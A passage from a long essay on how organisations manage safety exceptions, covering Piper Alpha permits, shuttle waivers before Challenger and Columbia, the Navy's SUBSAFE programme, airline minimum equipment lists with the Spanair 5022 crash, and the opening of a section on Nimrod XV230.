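Cullen made 106 recommendations. A minister told Parliament that Cullen thought it neither necessary nor practicable for every company to use the same permit system (Hansard, *Offshore Installations*). The aim became to harmonise the different systems. This matters offshore because workers move between platforms, where a term like "suspended" may have different meanings. HSE later made common terminology one of the purposes of its guidance.

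The larger change was that operators had to show their platforms were safe. Offshore regulation had consisted mainly of detailed rules enforced by inspectors, and any practice the rules left out tended to go unexamined. Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified the main hazards and had a management system to control them. He also wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for developing oil and gas. HSE took over in April 1991, and regulations requiring safety cases came into force in 1992.

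In a safety case, a company has to explain how its permits work, which is more demanding than citing a rule. But people can write one in an office without checking how the work is done. Occidental could have truthfully written that its procedure required a joint inspection at the end of each job, while supervisors were leaving the forms on a desk. Cullen therefore asked that audits examine what people do as well as what the procedure requires.

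### When signing becomes a habit

Critics of permits object that signing them becomes routine, especially when many forms arrive at the start of a shift. A supervisor who had to issue twenty permits in the first hour would have three minutes for each, which is enough to read the form but not to walk to the worksite and look at a flange. Even a conscientious supervisor could sign for things nobody had checked.

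HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* recommends spreading permits over the day or providing more people to authorise them at busy times. Requiring fewer permits also seems sensible, because supervisors who have to sign one for changing a light bulb learn to sign without reading.

Electronic permits could deal with some of the other faults on Piper Alpha. Software can reject a form with a blank gas-test result and show the control room every open permit, whichever trade holds it. It could also block the return of pump A to service until somebody had dealt with the valve. That would work only if someone had already recorded that the valve belonged to the pump, because the valve had its own equipment number, PSV-504, and sat on a different floor. But software that lets a supervisor approve twenty permits with one click would make signing in batches easier.

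HSE advises companies to assess the risks of switching from paper to electronic permits, and to train people in the permit process as well as the software. This advice does not show that sites with electronic permits have fewer accidents. A convincing test would compare similar sites before and after the switch and check the records against the worksites in person, because software can ensure that forms are complete without ensuring that they are accurate.

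Later accidents give only a rough idea of how often permits fail. The same National Academies workshop heard about a near miss in May 2008 on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded two years later. Lillian Espinoza-Gala, who had served on a study group examining the explosion, said that a mechanic had failed to document a partly changed ballast valve and the rig almost sank. Two of the crew swam underwater to close it. Her account is one person's description of one event and doesn't mention whether the job had a permit, but the undocumented, half-finished valve job resembles the one on Piper Alpha. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, engineers had the impression that missing hand-back signatures were still a common fault in permit systems and that crews occasionally removed equipment without fitting a blind over the open pipe. Calculating a failure rate would require a random sample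 of permits, including those for jobs that ended without trouble.

Piper Alpha also weakens the case for auditing. A 1983 audit was right about the fire pumps, and a death in 1987 clearly exposed problems with the permits, but Occidental did not make the necessary changes after either. An audit finding therefore needs an owner and a deadline, just as an exception does. Auditors also have to talk to the people who do the work, during the hours when they do it. Macleod and Richardson ask managers when they last audited a critical procedure on a night shift. On Piper Alpha, such an audit would have meant asking the operators which jobs were open on pump A, then going up one floor to check.

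## Waivers on the space shuttle and on US Navy submarines

NASA's space shuttle managers had a formal waiver procedure and used it, whereas nobody at Flixborough saw a need for an exception and people on Piper Alpha skipped steps in the permit procedure. NASA's managers had signed a waiver for the type of rocket joint whose failure destroyed the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and they had thousands of waivers in force when Columbia broke up in February 2003. Each accident killed seven people. The US Navy became much stricter about exceptions on its submarines after a disaster in 1963. It has lost far fewer boats since then, although the waiver rules are only one possible reason.

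### A seal without a backup

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and workers stacked the segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty kept the burning gas off the rings. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint.

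The shuttle's 1977 requirements set a baseline rule that most systems be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end its mission successfully. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced how the joints came to fly without meeting this rule. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal faces of a joint bent apart, although Thiokol had expected them to press together. The wider gap could leave the second ring with nothing to seal against. Even so, in 1980 NASA put the joint in Criticality 1R, its category for parts whose failure could kill the crew but which have a backup. Yet according to the entry recording this classification, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

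After further tests, Marshall reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning it had no backup, on 17 December 1982. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers later told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

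An authorised manager granted the waiver in writing, but the managers behind it did not quite believe what it said. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme and approved the waiver, assumed that both rings would work unless several parts were at the wrong end of their permitted size ranges. The waiver did not mention this assumption, so nobody had to defend it. Weeks recalled that people considered the booster one of the least worrisome parts of the shuttle. The Commission found that Thiokol and Marshall kept writing "1R" on most of their problem reports, and that one tracking system still listed the joint that way five weeks after the accident. A manager reading those reports would have thought that the joint had a working backup.

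### Six waivers and a file closed by mistake

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected gas to reach the rings. After it damaged two more in February 1984, they worked out how much damage they could accept. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%.

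The damage on a flight in April 1985 went well beyond that. In a booster's nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and gas burned 0.032 inches into the second. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question.

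Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness, so this exception had a named owner who could stop a launch. But Mulloy had also set the constraint, and he ran the project that had to deliver the boosters. He judged the evidence for lifting the constraint, and nobody outside the project had to agree with him.

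Mulloy based his reasoning on the leak check, in which technicians pumped gas into the space between the rings of each joint before a flight. He explained that at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, but at 200 the gas would always blow through the putty, so a ring that passed the check must be able to seal. The joints between segments were already tested at the higher pressure, and now the nozzle joints would be too.

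Holes in the putty also let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The Commission found damage in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights when technicians checked the joints at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Mulloy accepted that the leak check was one cause of the holes, so his compensating measure probably made some damage more likely. Five of the six flights for which he waived the constraint came back with heat damage or erosion in a nozzle joint. No second ring eroded on any of them, so the higher pressure may have prevented a repeat of the worst damage, but erosion continued.

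Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the April flight had shown Thiokol's predictions of erosion in the nozzle joints to be wrong, and that NASA was relying on similar predictions for the joints between segments. Mulloy had not put a constraint on the joints between segments, and one of them failed on Challenger.

NASA required project offices to tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston about launch constraints, but Marshall did not. According to the Commission, Arnold Aldrich, by then the programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Neither the constraint nor the waivers appeared in the papers for the flight readiness reviews, the series of meetings at which managers certified each shuttle. The papers got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 an 18-page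 analysis that warned about cold weather became a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The programme had also dropped its requirement that Marshall report flight-safety problems to Houston in March 1983, the month of the first waiver.

Challenger's last flight had no recorded waiver of the constraint. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer still working on a fix for the seals, wrote the request to close the seal problem. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger flew five days later with the constraint still officially in force.

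The forecast for that morning was below freezing. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold rubber might not spring back fast enough to fill the gap. In a bench test at 50°F, an O-ring had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. Thiokol first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Its managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, against his deputy's advice.

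Managers who looked for a link between temperature and damage that night saw none, because they compared only the flights that had damage. Including the other flights makes the link obvious. The rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F.

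### Mistake or misconduct

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looks back on the decade she spent studying these decisions. She had chosen the case as an example of misconduct and expected to find the "amoral calculator" described in her article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, a manager whose self-interest or economic or political aims lead to deliberate wrongdoing. She concluded instead that the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules.

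Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to see repeated departures as acceptable when no disaster follows. Shuttle engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, their decision became a precedent and the starting point for the next analysis. Each step was small, and the people taking it could point to calculations and tests.

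Vaughan argues that the Commission misunderstood NASA's waivers. Its members used "waive" as if it meant "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed record of an extra review. She also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the documents for many other shuttle parts, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written many of the earlier analyses. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, testified that tests of the rings in the first fraction of a second after ignition had given him a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

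The philosopher Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejects this account. He argues that the managers made a culpable choice, and that following the reporting rules does not excuse them for keeping an urgent warning from their superiors. Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' resistance. Nobody told the crew about the seals either, so they could not decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable. Allinson also cites Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, who argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has a faulty design rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

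Some of Vaughan's evidence is weaker than she suggests. She accuses the Commission of writing that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called the joint "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo, when he had applied the word only to making no change. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history reports this correctly. Vaughan also treats Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" in July 1985 as routine, because NASA used the word for a standard category of failure. But in the same memo he described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not routine language. Her claim that people followed the rules is also hard to reconcile with Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint.

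The Commission's evidence is also incomplete. According to Vaughan, 15 working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. This would make the disagreement look more like a dispute between managers and engineers than it was.

Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 better than it fits the last night. Mulloy imposed the constraint himself, and earlier that year he had ordered a full review of past damage, which someone trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do. On the last night, engineers with the relevant expertise made a specific objection, and Reinartz rejected advice to pass it on. That does not prove he or anyone else thought the shuttle would probably be lost, but people can sincerely believe a risk is normal and still be at fault for not passing on a warning.

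On either account, NASA needed a reviewer from outside the project. A reviewer who had not taken part in the earlier decisions would have been less likely to treat them as precedents, and could have told Aldrich that the engineers disagreed. Marshall had safety staff, but they reported to the director whose organisation developed the hardware, and nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion that night.

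Boisjoly had another objection to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." An explanation based on culture can leave nobody answerable, which naming an owner is supposed to prevent.

### Columbia and the 3,233 waivers

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger but still relied heavily on waivers. By 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 items in Criticality 1 and 1R, and 3,233 of them had waivers, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

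At least 1,160 of the shuttle's waivers were old. About three-quarters of its most critical items were exceptions, so a waiver was a weak sign that an item was unusually dangerous. NASA would have had to review about 13 waivers each working day to cover them all once a year. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a Space.com article, reported that the newspaper Florida Today had counted 1,672 waivers for flaws that could destroy an orbiter, twice the number at the time of Challenger. The newspaper presumably used a narrower definition than the Board.

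The foam loss that destroyed Columbia violated a baseline rule that the external fuel tank should not shed debris that could damage the shuttle. The Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Early in the programme, engineers treated the strikes as a serious threat to the shuttle. As shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to think of foam damage as a maintenance matter for technicians to repair between flights. This greatly changed the review it received, because it no longer had to be resolved or justified before the next launch, as a threat to the crew would be, and the repairs only had to fit the schedule.

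In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of the boosters. Managers had classified earlier losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but they did not classify this one that way. They asked the tank project to find the cause by December, then moved the deadline to February 2003. Two shuttles launched in the meantime, and the second was Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January, foam from the same part of the tank broke a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February. The people who wanted to fly had been able to postpone the foam review's deadline until after the flight.

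Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement is to prove that it is safe. Vaughan, who helped write the Board's report, compares the accident with Challenger in *System Effects*. Every mission produced anomalies, so neither burned O-rings nor falling foam stood out as a sign of danger.

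### Taking waivers away from the programme

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, keep the hazard records and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, as reported by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

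On the shuttle, this authority would have made both critical decisions that managers kept for themselves. Mulloy could not have lifted his own constraint, and the programme could not have reclassified the foam. However, an authority with no stake in the schedule has little reason to approve a waiver. Someone who refuses every waiver will never be blamed for an accident, but may ground a shuttle over a trivial flaw.

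NASA accepted the Board's recommendations for returning to flight before assessing what they would involve. A critique published by SpaceRef suggested that this might have been a mistake, since NASA already had its own list of hardware risks and could have compared the recommendations with it. NASA began its work on waivers by clearing out the old ones. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said that removing the "clutter and out-of-date paperwork" would keep managers' attention on the real problems.

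In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, with named engineers to decide on particular systems. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it soon replaced this arrangement with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They are independent of the programmes but do not have the sole power that the Board recommended. Today a manager must also accept the risk, and a disagreement can go as far as the administrator, who is also responsible for the schedule.

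Griffin faced such a decision in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its tank. Griffin overruled them and accepted the risk. The two officials did not take their objection further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, though that is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, he answered for the decision by name, and the shelter was a real compensating measure, none of which was true of Moore's launch decision in 1986.

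### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably burst, and that the spray had caused an electrical fault that shut down the reactor. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Some analysts have since argued that the electrical fault came first.

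Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, a senior Navy engineer, told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that the shipyard had already found substandard pipe joints during Thresher's last refit. The boat had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, and 14% were below standard. At that rate, about 420 joints on the boat would have been defective. But the shipyard was only supposed to test as many as it could without delaying the boat.

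The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow certification programme. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or bring the boat back to the surface if water gets in. The Navy certifies the design, materials, manufacture and testing of these parts. Each needs "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or test result that somebody else can check. A welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not count, and the Navy does not certify a joint with missing records, even if it is probably fine. After certification, any job that disturbs one of these parts needs its own controls and new evidence. Crews and shipyards must also repeat certain inspections for the boat to keep diving to its full depth.

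Suppose a shipyard finds that a weld on a seawater pipe is thinner than the specification requires. The yard would normally repair it. To leave it as it is, the yard has to document the departure and get outside approval. The submarine's programme manager controls the budget and schedule but cannot approve the thin weld alone. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which studied SUBSAFE as a model for NASA, the manager needs agreement from two other organisations, one that has the final say on technical requirements and one that checks compliance with them. The Board found that the Navy granted few waivers, while NASA's requirements were easier to waive.

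The technical authority decides which solutions are safe enough, and the programme manager chooses among those based on cost and schedule. The safety and quality office then checks the evidence that people did what they had agreed to do. An engineer who approved the thin weld would therefore not audit that approval.

The Navy carries out two types of audit. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, auditors check a sample of its records and installed equipment, and the Navy must resolve what they find before it approves sea trials. The second type covers the practices of each shipyard and contractor, whichever boat they are working on. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reports in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that staff from the field also audit headquarters. This seems a good way to find headquarters requirements that don't work in a shipyard.

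SUBSAFE has had its own problems with normalised deviance. Sullivan told the committee that the Navy set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985, 22 years after the programme began. The office's audits and several equipment failures led to a wider review, which the loss of Challenger made more urgent. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent, and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had strict rules throughout, but it took outside auditors to discover that people were following them less closely.

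### What the record of losses can show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Since Thresher it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board and was not SUBSAFE certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines between the loss of Thresher and October 2026.

This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because the early period includes two world wars and some primitive boats. A fairer starting point is the end of the Second World War. From September 1945 to April 1963 the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. Some bias remains, because the Navy started SUBSAFE in response to the loss of Thresher, so the period before the programme was bound to end with a loss. The table shows the probability that chance alone would put at least as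 many of the losses in the earlier period if the yearly risk had never changed.

| Starting point | Losses before SUBSAFE | Losses since | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 16 in 48 years | 1 in 63 years | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| September 1945 | 3 in 18 years | 1 in 63 years | About 3% |
| September 1945, leaving out Thresher | 2 in 18 years | 1 in 63 years | About 12% |

Submarines almost certainly became safer at some point after 1915, but the evidence that they became safer in 1963 is much weaker. Thresher is the only clear post-war loss of the type that SUBSAFE was meant to prevent, and a single event is not enough to calculate a rate. The other two post-war losses were of types that SUBSAFE was not aimed at: Cochino sank after battery explosions and fires, and Stickleback after a collision.

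Whether Scorpion should count against the programme is also debatable. The Navy had postponed the boat's full SUBSAFE work to get it back to sea sooner and limited its diving depth in the meantime, so Scorpion sailed under an exception with a compensating measure. Nobody has established why it sank, so certification might not have saved it. But a safety programme should not get credit for a perfect record among certified boats if the Navy can send uncertified ones to sea.

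The figures also leave out submarines lost in port. SUBSAFE does not cover fire, and in 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami. The Navy scrapped the boat because repairs would have cost too much.

Several other things changed between the two periods:

- Nuclear submarines replaced diesel-electric ones, which spent more time on the surface, where collisions are likelier, and depended on large batteries that could give off explosive hydrogen.
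- The fleet shrank from more than 200 submarines in the Second World War to about 70 today, so there are fewer boats to lose.
- Sonar, navigation and charts improved.
- The nuclear programme brought stricter selection and training of crews.
- The Navy replaced many brazed pipe joints with welded ones, and fitted a system that empties the ballast tanks quickly in an emergency.

The last of these was part of the response to Thresher, but it consists of engineering controls, which would help even if nobody reviewed waivers. As a rough comparison, Britain's navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE existed, although its fleet is smaller and it has shared a good deal of American submarine technology. The best evidence for the US Navy's waiver rules is probably the review in the 1980s, when independent auditors caught a decline in standards before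 it led to the loss of a submarine.

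## Airliners flown with failed equipment

NASA and the Navy considered each waiver when it was requested. Airlines would struggle to do that, because parts fail on airliners every day and the crew at the gate may have only minutes to decide whether to leave. Airlines therefore do most of the review before a part fails. An airline's minimum equipment list (MEL) is a set of approved standing exceptions that states which items on an aircraft may be out of order at takeoff, under what conditions and for how long.

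According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), everything that affects an aircraft's airworthiness must work unless the minimum equipment list allows otherwise. If the people who write the list forget an item, its failure grounds the aircraft. At Flixborough, by contrast, the bypass went ahead because nobody thought it needed a review.

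### From the master list to the cockpit

Each type of aircraft has a master list of equipment it may fly without. In the United States, the manufacturer proposes the list and a board of FAA specialists develops it. Most items are listed because some flights don't need them. An aircraft can do without de-icing equipment if it will meet no ice, or without a landing light in daylight. An airline that wants to add an item must explain what the item does, how much extra work its loss would give the crew, and what the next most critical failure would be.

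The airline then writes its own list for its own aircraft, and an FAA inspector approves it. This list can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and it must be more specific. Where the master list allows a navigation instrument to be out of order "as required by" the regulations, the airline must spell out what the regulations require, for example that the flight stay below about 24,000 feet.

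Many entries come with compensating measures. The letter M marks a maintenance procedure, such as locking a valve shut, which a mechanic normally carries out before the flight. The letter O marks an operating procedure, such as planning a different route, which the crew usually carries out.

Suppose a landing light fails and the captain records it in the aircraft's logbook at 10 am on 26 January. A mechanic checks the list, which allows the aircraft to fly without the light, but only by day. The mechanic isolates the light, puts a label by the switch and signs the logbook to defer the repair. The dispatcher adds the restriction to the flight's release papers.

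The captain then decides whether to take the aircraft. European Union rules let captains refuse even when the list permits the flight, according to *Report A-032/2008* (2011) from Spain's air accident investigation commission, CIAIAC. This safeguard is useful because the captain may know something the list's writers could not, for example that today's flight is running late and might land after dark.

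### Deadlines and extensions

Every deferred repair has a deadline that depends on the item's category. The day of discovery does not count toward it. The table gives the American rules.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated in the list for each item | Only with the FAA's approval |
| B | 3 calendar days | The airline can approve one, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | The airline can approve one, of up to 10 days |
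| D | 120 calendar days | Only with the FAA's approval |

If the landing light is in category C, the airline has until midnight at the end of 5 February to replace it. If the new part has not arrived by then, the airline can extend the deadline to 15 February itself, but it should notify the FAA within 24 hours of approving the extension. The FAA must agree to any further extension, and it can withdraw the airline's power to approve its own extensions if it finds abuse. The restriction ends once the mechanic has fitted and tested the new light.

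British rules differ slightly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ARO.OPS.205 Minimum equipment list approval* lets it approve an airline's procedure for extending category D items as well as B and C. Its *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list* has asked airlines for the name and position of whoever controls extensions, so a named person is accountable for each missed deadline.

NASA left many shuttle waivers in force for years without reviewing them. An airline that does nothing about a deferred repair loses the use of the aircraft, so it has a strong reason to track such repairs. The FAA also expects supervisors to review how many deferred items each aircraft has, why any repair is late and when it will be done.

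An auditor could check how well an airline meets its repair deadlines by comparing the date of each deferral with the date of the repair, but would also need to know which MEL item the mechanic used, because that determines the deadline. CIAIAC examined six months of logbook entries for one aircraft belonging to the Spanish airline Spanair, excluding routine inspections. About 76% did not cite the applicable maintenance instructions, and some did not identify the MEL item. This review of one aircraft's records did not measure whether repairs were late, but records like these would make lateness hard to measure.

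### Spanair flight 5022

That aircraft, a twin-engine MD-82, crashed on takeoff from Madrid on 20 August 2008. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died and the other 18 were seriously injured.

The crew had first tried to leave about an hour earlier. At 13:26, with clearance to take off for Gran Canaria, they told the control tower they had a slight problem and had to leave the runway. A probe on the fuselage that measures the outside air temperature was reading up to 104°C. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it in flight, was running on the ground, when it should have been off.

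The flight recorder later showed that this was one of six such episodes since 18 August. Crews had logged this one and two earlier ones. After those two entries, technicians in Madrid and Barcelona had tested the system, failed to reproduce the fault and returned the aircraft to service.

Two technicians met the aircraft when it returned to its stand. One consulted item 30.8 of Spanair's list, a category C item that allowed a flight without the probe heater if nobody expected icing. After radioing his shift supervisor, who also checked the list, he proposed pulling the circuit breaker that supplied the heater, and the captain agreed. Spanair had authorised a replacement aircraft if needed, but the crew had decided to wait for the technicians' assessment.

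A second person had therefore checked the exception, which depended on the weather and expired after ten days, and the captain could have refused it. Spanair's maintenance chief in Madrid said a technician would have tried to fix the fault after the day's flights.

Pulling the breaker also cut power to the panel that gives the automatic throttle its thrust setting, so the crew had to set takeoff thrust by hand. Another entry in the list, item 34.9, covered the loss of the probe and the thrust system together, but the maintenance chief saw no need to consult it because the list did not connect the two items. The pilots noticed the problem and discussed it several times between starting the engines and taking off.

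They also forgot to extend the flaps and slats, the panels on the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. Setting them was the last item on the after-start checklist, but the captain interrupted at that point to have the first officer request permission to taxi. The pilots missed the error in two later checks. In the second, the first officer recited the expected settings, and neither pilot compared them with the instruments.

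An alarm should have sounded when the crew advanced the throttles with the flaps and slats retracted, but it did not. The aircraft lifted off, stalled at once, climbed no higher than 40 feet and hit the ground about 14 seconds later. The crew did not recognise the stall warnings, and the first officer wondered aloud whether an engine had failed.

CIAIAC attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after a series of mistakes and omissions, with the silent alarm and poor coordination between the pilots as contributing factors. COPAC, the professional body for Spanish airline pilots, disputed the report. Its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) argued that the report did not meet the purpose of an accident investigation and that parts of it could lead readers to misunderstand its conclusions.

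### The relay that might explain both faults

The heater and the alarm shared a relay called R2-5. On the ground, this relay switched the heater off and the alarm on. At Madrid, the heater ran on the ground and the alarm did not sound. Both would happen if the whole relay behaved as though the aircraft were in the air.

The relay was a well-known cause of the heater fault. CIAIAC searched maintenance records for more than 100 aircraft over 15 years and found 26 cases of probes heating on the ground. Technicians had fixed 25 of them by replacing the relay. Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the design, traced 72 of 90 cases to the relay.

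But the evidence that the relay disabled the alarm is weaker. Investigators recovered the relay from the wreckage and found that two contacts in the heater's circuit had at some point fused and then separated, which could explain why the fault was intermittent. In tests, though, one set of stuck contacts did not stop the others from working, so the alarm should still have received its signal. A failure of the relay's coil or power supply would have affected both circuits, but the coil worked when investigators tested it, and other systems on the same supply seem to have worked normally before takeoff. CIAIAC concluded that it could not reliably establish why the alarm had failed.

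The alarm had a separate breaker, so the technicians did not switch it off by pulling this one. But if the relay was failing, they removed the visible symptom and left the cause in place. The manufacturer's wiring diagrams showed that the relay controlled the heater. The technician who consulted the list said he had not suspected a link with the alarm, and the maintenance manual gave no troubleshooting steps for a heater that ran on the ground.

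European rules did not require him to look for the cause before he deferred the repair. According to CIAIAC, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) thought that doing so would not improve safety as long as airlines used the list correctly. That seems right for a burnt-out bulb but less convincing for a heater that runs at the wrong time, because the heater works and the fault is in something that controls it. The people who approved item 30.8 had to consider whether an aircraft could fly safely without a heated probe, but they had much less reason to consider what else a heater fault might indicate.

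Testing the alarm would have been quicker than diagnosing the relay. The alarm was not on Spanair's list of equipment that an aircraft could fly without, so the aircraft could not legally have left if somebody had found that the alarm was not working. After an MD-82 crashed at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted and its alarm silent, the manufacturer recommended that airlines test the alarm before every flight. A test at the stand would have revealed the fault only if the alarm had already failed by then, and nobody knows whether it had.

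In June 2007, a related aircraft, an MD-83, took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted, and rolled almost 60 degrees to each side before the crew gained enough speed to recover. In this case, the investigators did find out why the alarm was silent. According to CIAIAC's *Report IN 022 2007*, a breaker in the system that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground had been open since a maintenance check the night before. The alarm works only on the ground, and the open breaker put its circuits in the same state as if the aircraft were already flying.

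### When exceptions interact

The people who approve an entry in a minimum equipment list usually consider one failure at a time. But an aircraft can have several deferred repairs, and two failures that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. On Piper Alpha, two separate permits for work on the same pump contributed to the disaster.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly as open exceptions accumulate. Each of n exceptions can pair with n−1 others, and counting each pair only once gives n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five exceptions make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. A list of 300 would make 44,850, too many for a board to study individually. Most would not matter, such as a broken reading lamp paired with a failed probe heater. The dangerous pairs are likely to be items that back each other up, share a component or need the crew's attention at the same time.

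Some entries deal with this by requiring another item to work. For example, the master list that covered Spanair's aircraft allowed flight without the parking brake indicator, but only if the anti-skid system and the takeoff alarm were working. This is a good solution for pairs of failures that somebody has anticipated.

Airlines rely on judgement for the rest. EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) requires the introduction to each master list to address multiple failures. The FAA advises staff to consider how several deferred items could affect a flight and what else might fail on the way. Captains and dispatchers can follow this advice only if they know something about how the systems connect.

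Short deadlines also help, because shortening repair times reduces the number of pairs of open defects more than proportionally. Suppose an aircraft develops a new deferred defect every five days on average, at random, and each takes ten days to repair. On average, it will have two open defects and two pairs of open defects at a time. If the airline halves the repair time, the average number of open defects falls by half, to one, but the average number of pairs falls by three-quarters, to a half.

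On flight 5022, however, nobody knew that the alarm had failed, so it was not on any list of deferred repairs, and counting the open exceptions would not have revealed the danger. A reviewer would have had to ask which other systems depended on the parts that controlled the heater, and whether anyone had tested those systems. The ten-day deadline could not have helped either, because the aircraft crashed about half an hour after the technicians deferred the repair.

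## Nimrod XV230 and the effects of naming one accountable person

The airline captains and shuttle managers in the earlier cases mostly knew which decisions were theirs, but in Britain's Ministry of Defence in the early 2000s, it was hard to tell who was responsible for the safety of an ageing aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one such aircraft, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The ministry responded by giving named officers a personal legal duty for lives at risk in military flying. Britain's banks have a similar system, and psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when they are held accountable for them.

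### The fire and the safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its last minutes in a speech to the offshore oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air when the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

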